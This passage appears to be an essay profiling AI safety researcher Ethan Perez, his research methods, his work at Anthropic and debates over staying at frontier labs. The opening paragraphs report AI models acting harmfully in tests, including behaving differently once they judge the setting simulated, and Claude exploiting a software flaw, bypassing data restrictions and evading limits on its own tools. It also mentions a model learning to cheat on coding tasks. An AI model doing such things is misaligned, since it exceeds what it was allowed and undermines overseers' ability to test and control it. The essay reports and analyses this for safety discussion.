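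The incidents also show a weakness in laboratory testing. Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its checks before release. When its researchers later recreated the main elements in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. Researchers can't easily tell from such a test whether the same model would attack a system it believed was real.

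A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four milder kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact. They matter mostly because some occurred during everyday internal use, so an elaborate scenario can't explain them. Perez does not appear to have commented publicly on either report.

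### How he chooses projects

In the model organisms work, the researchers started with an outcome they feared and worked backwards to an experiment, which Perez calls back-chaining. Much of his other research has involved forward-chaining, where he starts with a technique or result that looks promising and works out along the way which problem it helps with. He described both in *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), an interview with the researchers Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, and said he often switched between them within a single project.

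His best example of forward-chaining is the project that became model-written evaluations. At first Perez spent about a fifth of his time on it, writing some test questions himself and commissioning others from Surge, a data-labelling company. Each round took about a week, and the questions were harder to write than he had expected. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would spend the weekend getting a language model to write them. By the end of it he had a set of working tests, and he switched from his main project to this one.

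The switch was easy because he had a better project to compare the main one with. Perez thinks researchers often stay too long on work that is making only a little progress, because continuing always looks useful if they don't consider the alternatives. He finds it easier to leave a project for a more exciting one than to leave because it has failed.

Perez likes experiments that run overnight, and considers a month's wait for the first result a warning sign. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, and suggested that RLHF might be one. Before committing to a project, he often writes two pages on the problem, the proposed solution and the experiments, and sends them to people whose judgement he respects. He said the most useful criticism at this stage is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded.

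Perez said that he didn't have "particularly strong or great alignment intuitions". To judge what matters, he relies partly on colleagues and partly on his sense of which topics people have long discussed without turning them into experiments. In a separate comment on LessWrong, he wrote that language models change so quickly that researchers should rarely get stuck. If the easy discoveries on one problem have run out, there are probably others on related problems.

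This doesn't work for everything. By 2024 Perez thought adversarial robustness had become urgent, because people would soon be able to trick models into doing serious harm. Back-chaining is better for urgent problems, and also when it is unclear what an experiment should demonstrate. Hubinger spent a week just thinking about which model organisms would be worth making, and this partly led to *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known product of Perez's experimental agenda.

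His advice to junior researchers also has limits. He thought they should usually work on one project at a time, because someone new who spends only 20 hours a week on a project may use nearly all of that time catching up. He also warned that pure forward-chaining works less well without a mentor to suggest a direction. But his main message was that newcomers spend too long reading. He said they can lose months to criticisms of every possible project when they could have learned something from an hour-long experiment.

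### Whether ideas or execution limit progress

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who said that Perez "sure is not someone I'd point to" as an example of choosing good projects. The commenter thought Perez's method amounted to doing what was quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talked about. The commenter expected this to reliably produce publications, but with "basically-zero counterfactual impact", since someone else would probably have done something similar anyway.

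Perez's own stories give this some support. His red-teaming paper began at DeepMind as a search for difficult questions for testing methods such as debate. He was looking through datasets of Google searches when a colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model. He tried it, and the results were so good that he changed the whole project. In 2024 he said the idea now sounded obvious. An idea that seems obvious within two or three years would probably have occurred to someone else, but having it earlier is still worth something if there isn't much time.

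Perez replied in April 2024 with caveats that he said he should have included in the interview. He said that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He also said that forward-chaining was controversial on the forum, though less so among machine-learning researchers, and that he was enthusiastic about back-chaining too. He favoured moving quickly because he thought some fairly promising agendas had too few people working on them, or almost nobody, and a researcher who worked fast and well might double the good work on one of them.

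Model organisms seem to have been such an agenda. In 2023 Perez and his co-authors were surprised that almost nobody was working on them, since a new demonstration could take as little as a day. The commenter's argument is weaker in a case like this, where the idea was available but few people were acting on it, than for a popular topic with many capable researchers, where an extra paper may bring a result forward by only a few months.

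Perez suspected that the underlying disagreement was about whether alignment mostly lacks ideas or people to carry them out. He conceded that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve. They would gain little from running the experiments faster, and might do better to spend a month reading and thinking, which Perez usually advises against.

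## The case for working inside a frontier AI company

If alignment needs more people running experiments, as Perez believes, they still have to decide where to work. Many experiments don't require a job at a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Perez worked on the Inverse Scaling Prize and on learning from written feedback before he joined Anthropic in 2022, and nostalgebraist needed only OpenAI's public interface to challenge his sycophancy results. The case for working at Anthropic therefore depends on what it offers that a university or non-profit can't, and Perez has said surprisingly little about that.

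### His own reasons

Perez does not appear to have published an explanation of why he joined Anthropic or why he stays. The clearest benefit he has mentioned is his colleagues. In the 2024 interview about choosing projects, he said it helps to be around people with reasonable intuitions, because they draw you towards the more interesting problems. He said this had helped him a lot at Anthropic, "but you can have that at lots of other places, too". In the same interview he praised the staff of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, for their criticism of his project plans.

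Access to models and computing power is a more obvious reason. He didn't give it, but some of his remarks suggest that it matters. When Balesni asked what tools his outside collaborators were missing, Perez named a reliable implementation of RLHF. He said the learning algorithm is hard to get right for language models, runs slowly and needs a lot of tuning, and he had not heard of a freely available version that was clearly good enough. He also guessed that the first RLHF experiments had taken OpenAI many months of skilled work. A company that trains its products this way has already done that work. But he was speaking in early 2024, and he said the most useful tools change about every six months.

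Perez came closest to discussing influence on safety practice when he explained why he was working on adversarial robustness. He said some safety problems had to be solved "before we continue scaling up", and called this the idea behind responsible scaling plans, in which a company commits to having certain safeguards ready before it trains or releases more capable models. Under such a policy, a safety team's results can affect whether the company goes ahead, which is more influence than most papers have. However, Perez was explaining his choice of research topic rather than why he works at an AI company.

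Perez's later work on "constitutional classifiers", which he lists on LessWrong among his main contributions, shows the advantage more concretely. These filters make it much harder to trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. Researchers anywhere could invent one, but only the company that runs the model can put it between the model and its users.

In a 2023 comment, Perez discussed research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reaches its answers, which is less true of larger models on some tasks. A reader had objected that almost everyone would use whichever model performed best. Perez replied that an "aligned actor" in a high-stakes setting might prefer to give up some performance for safety, and gave the example of an alignment researcher at a lab who was using AI to make progress on alignment. He was arguing about which model to use, not where people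 should work, but his example depends on labs employing people who would make that choice.

The best-known argument for Anthropic's existence is that if someone is going to build very powerful AI, it had better be a company that takes the danger seriously. Perez does not appear to have made this argument in public. Jacob Coxon, a critic who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, recently attributed it to his former colleagues. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that, by Coxon's account, they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so they have the best chance of working out how to build such systems safely. Perez may well agree, but his job is not enough to show that he does.

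### Research with people outside the company

In the 2024 interview, Perez said that he did "a lot of external collaborations" through MATS and the Astra Fellowship, which both pair newer researchers with experienced ones. One of his interviewers, Henry Sleight, was an Astra fellow working with him at the time. Sleight's project was to find a good way of fine-tuning models to resist adversarial attacks, starting with models available through a company's interface and then moving to ones that anyone can download. MATS still listed Perez on its website in late 2026. Anthropic also has a Fellows programme, which funds outside researchers to work on safety projects with its staff.

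Perez was also relaxed about other organisations pursuing his ideas. Balesni asked what to do when two groups want to start the same project and can't easily work together. Perez thought one of them should take it, and said that in such cases he was pleased to be able to do something else. He recommended a half-hour conversation first, because the two groups are usually solving somewhat different problems.

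This suggests he thinks a large share of useful safety research can happen outside frontier companies. Outsiders can prompt a commercial model, fine-tune it through an interface or do what they like with an open one. Perez said OpenAI's fine-tuning service had made his collaborators' work much easier because it let them train a model with a single command and chose reasonable settings.

Some safety research is much harder to do outside the company. The 2025 study in which a model learned to cheat used real coding tasks from Claude's development, and Anthropic found some of the unintended actions it reported in 2026 by looking at how its models were used internally. An outsider could do neither without the company's permission. This is probably the best argument for having safety researchers inside, but it applies to only part of Perez's work, and a company could weaken it by giving outsiders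 more access.

### Selling shares to fund safety work

In the autumn of 2025, Perez and a co-author published a LessWrong post called *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now rather than later*. They thought that people who own shares in frontier labs and intend to give some of the proceeds to AI safety should consider selling most of the shares set aside for giving and donating the money immediately. They described themselves as "somewhat confident" and admitted that the piece was one-sided because they expected readers to know the case for waiting.

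They began with the prospect of a funding glut. They estimated that the AI safety community was worth tens of billions of dollars but spent only hundreds of millions a year, including about $100 million on technical research. Safety-minded Anthropic shareholders alone probably had many billions, and often planned to give away up to 80% of it. They expected much more of this wealth, most of it in shares that are hard to sell, to become available within one or two years, when many donors would be looking for good projects at once. They thought that if Anthropic's value rose fivefold again, several employees might each start something comparable to Open Philanthropy.

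Meanwhile, good projects lacked money. Perez and his co-author were particularly concerned about funding for efforts to influence US policy, on which safety advocates spent only around $10 million a year. Figures in the AI industry had just announced plans to spend more than $100 million on opposing regulation. Waiting for shares to rise might not help, because the opponents would get richer from the same boom. And once voters cared a lot about AI, politicians would pay more attention to public opinion and donations might achieve less.

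They next argued that early donations make later ones more useful. A small organisation that gets money now can hire people and be ready to spend much more in two years. Relationships with politicians also take time to build, and modest laws can prepare the way for stronger ones. Their example was the limited US Civil Rights Act of 1957, which came before the much broader acts of 1964 and 1965.

Finally, they argued that the community had too much of its money in a few companies. People who still wanted to bet on AI could buy shares in Nvidia or Google, which are easy to sell. Another reason not to wait was that, as they had said, soaring lab shares would probably mean powerful AI was close.

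Giving early has turned out to mean missing a large potential gain. Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) made a similar case for it that December, when people were discussing a $300 billion valuation for Anthropic. By the following September, Nolan reported that the company hoped to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. On those figures, a donor who kept Anthropic shares instead of giving early might have around six times as much to give. The advice was still right if a dollar did more than six times as much good in 2025 as it would after the listing. That seems possible for a promising group that would otherwise have closed, or for a law that had one chance to pass. It seems less likely for safety donations in general, especially since donors who wait also learn more about where to give. Perez and his co-author had expected the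 shares to do well and thought their conclusion would still hold, but they didn't say how large a rise would change their minds.

The post shows that Perez saw the following year or two as unusually important for funding and policy. He also urged lab employees to send billions of dollars elsewhere, which fits his work with outside researchers and suggests he didn't think only the labs could make AI safe.

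The concentration of wealth shown by these figures also creates a conflict of interest among Anthropic's safety staff. Many of the people best placed to say that a model is too dangerous to release would lose money if the company agreed with them. Perez and his co-author treated the concentration mainly as an investment risk. A promise to donate the money only partly removes the conflict, because an employee who plans to give away 80% of a fortune still wants it to be large, and can tell themselves, perhaps correctly, that a higher share price means more money for safety. Selling early removes more of the conflict. Perez does not appear to have said publicly what shares he holds or has sold.

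### A request for more time

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worry that AI systems will soon do most AI research, and that their abilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not call for an immediate one.

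Perez signed as "Alignment Team Lead, Anthropic". A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 533 of them from Anthropic. Perez was one of only 70 who left a public comment. He wrote that, at the current rate of progress, the companies' safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to head off new dangers to society, and that they would eventually face problems that took longer to solve.

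Signing took little courage at Anthropic because Amodei and several other co-founders had signed, and the company endorsed the statement. People could also sign for different reasons. Jeremy Hadfield, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he didn't think the pace of progress was dangerous yet, while his colleague Luke Bennett saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively.

The comment is more informative than the signature because it is the closest Perez has come to saying publicly what safety teams inside companies can and can't do. He thinks they are preventing real harm, but he doesn't expect them to keep up indefinitely. He did not say which problems they would fail to handle, or when.

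### Whether to stay

Coxon had signed the same statement. Six weeks later he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

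Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private firms should not be making such decisions alone. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from the company's success.

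Fortune counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from resigning researchers more senior than Coxon, and says the main difference is the size of the audience. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike objected then to how OpenAI treated safety, whereas Coxon objects to the whole race. Leike later joined Anthropic and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee there.

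Coxon also addressed people in Perez's position. According to Nolan, he called on other employees to follow his lead and asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". That wording could cover protesting from the inside as well as resigning.

Two of Perez's colleagues answered Coxon publicly, and both largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team but was speaking for himself, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He wrote that companies carry on because of commercial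 pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These replies are a rather weak defence of staying. Hubinger and Marks accept most of Coxon's premises, and their explanation of why the companies keep going is close to his. But the replies show that employees can say such things in public and keep their jobs, at least for now. A warning from the person in charge of alignment science may also carry more weight than one from somebody who has left.

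Joe Carlsmith had faced the same choice from outside the companies. At the end of October 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, where he had written at length about the risk of AI seeking power, for a job at Anthropic due to begin in mid-November. He was to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses the move and the wider question of safety-minded people working at AI companies. The job itself is part of the case for joining, because outsiders can criticise that document but only Anthropic can decide what goes into it. He hoped to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see the shares lose value, though he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". He too signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

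Coxon, Perez, Hubinger and Carlsmith agreed in July that the world might need a way to slow AI down. Their actions suggest they disagree about whether to keep working at Anthropic in the meantime. The answer depends partly on the job. Losing a pretraining researcher may slightly slow the company's work on its next model, but if a safety researcher leaves, the company may build that model just as fast and check it less carefully.

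This favours Perez staying, but a serious counterargument is that good safety work can speed up the race that Coxon objected to. Under a responsible scaling plan, a company is supposed to hold back a model it can't protect against misuse, so a team that makes a better filter removes a reason to delay its release. Well-known safety researchers also make a company look more trustworthy to customers, governments and graduates choosing jobs. How much this matters depends on whether the company would have held the model back without these researchers. If it would have released the model anyway, the filter prevents harm without speeding up the release.

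That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Nolan attributes this partly to employees' concern, which is some evidence that people inside a company can change what it does. But both companies were also reportedly working on more powerful models, and OpenAI began training one on 28 August.

Perez does not appear to have replied publicly to Coxon. His July comment fits either choice, since someone who expects the safety teams to fall behind could stay to help them for as long as possible or leave to push for the extra time.
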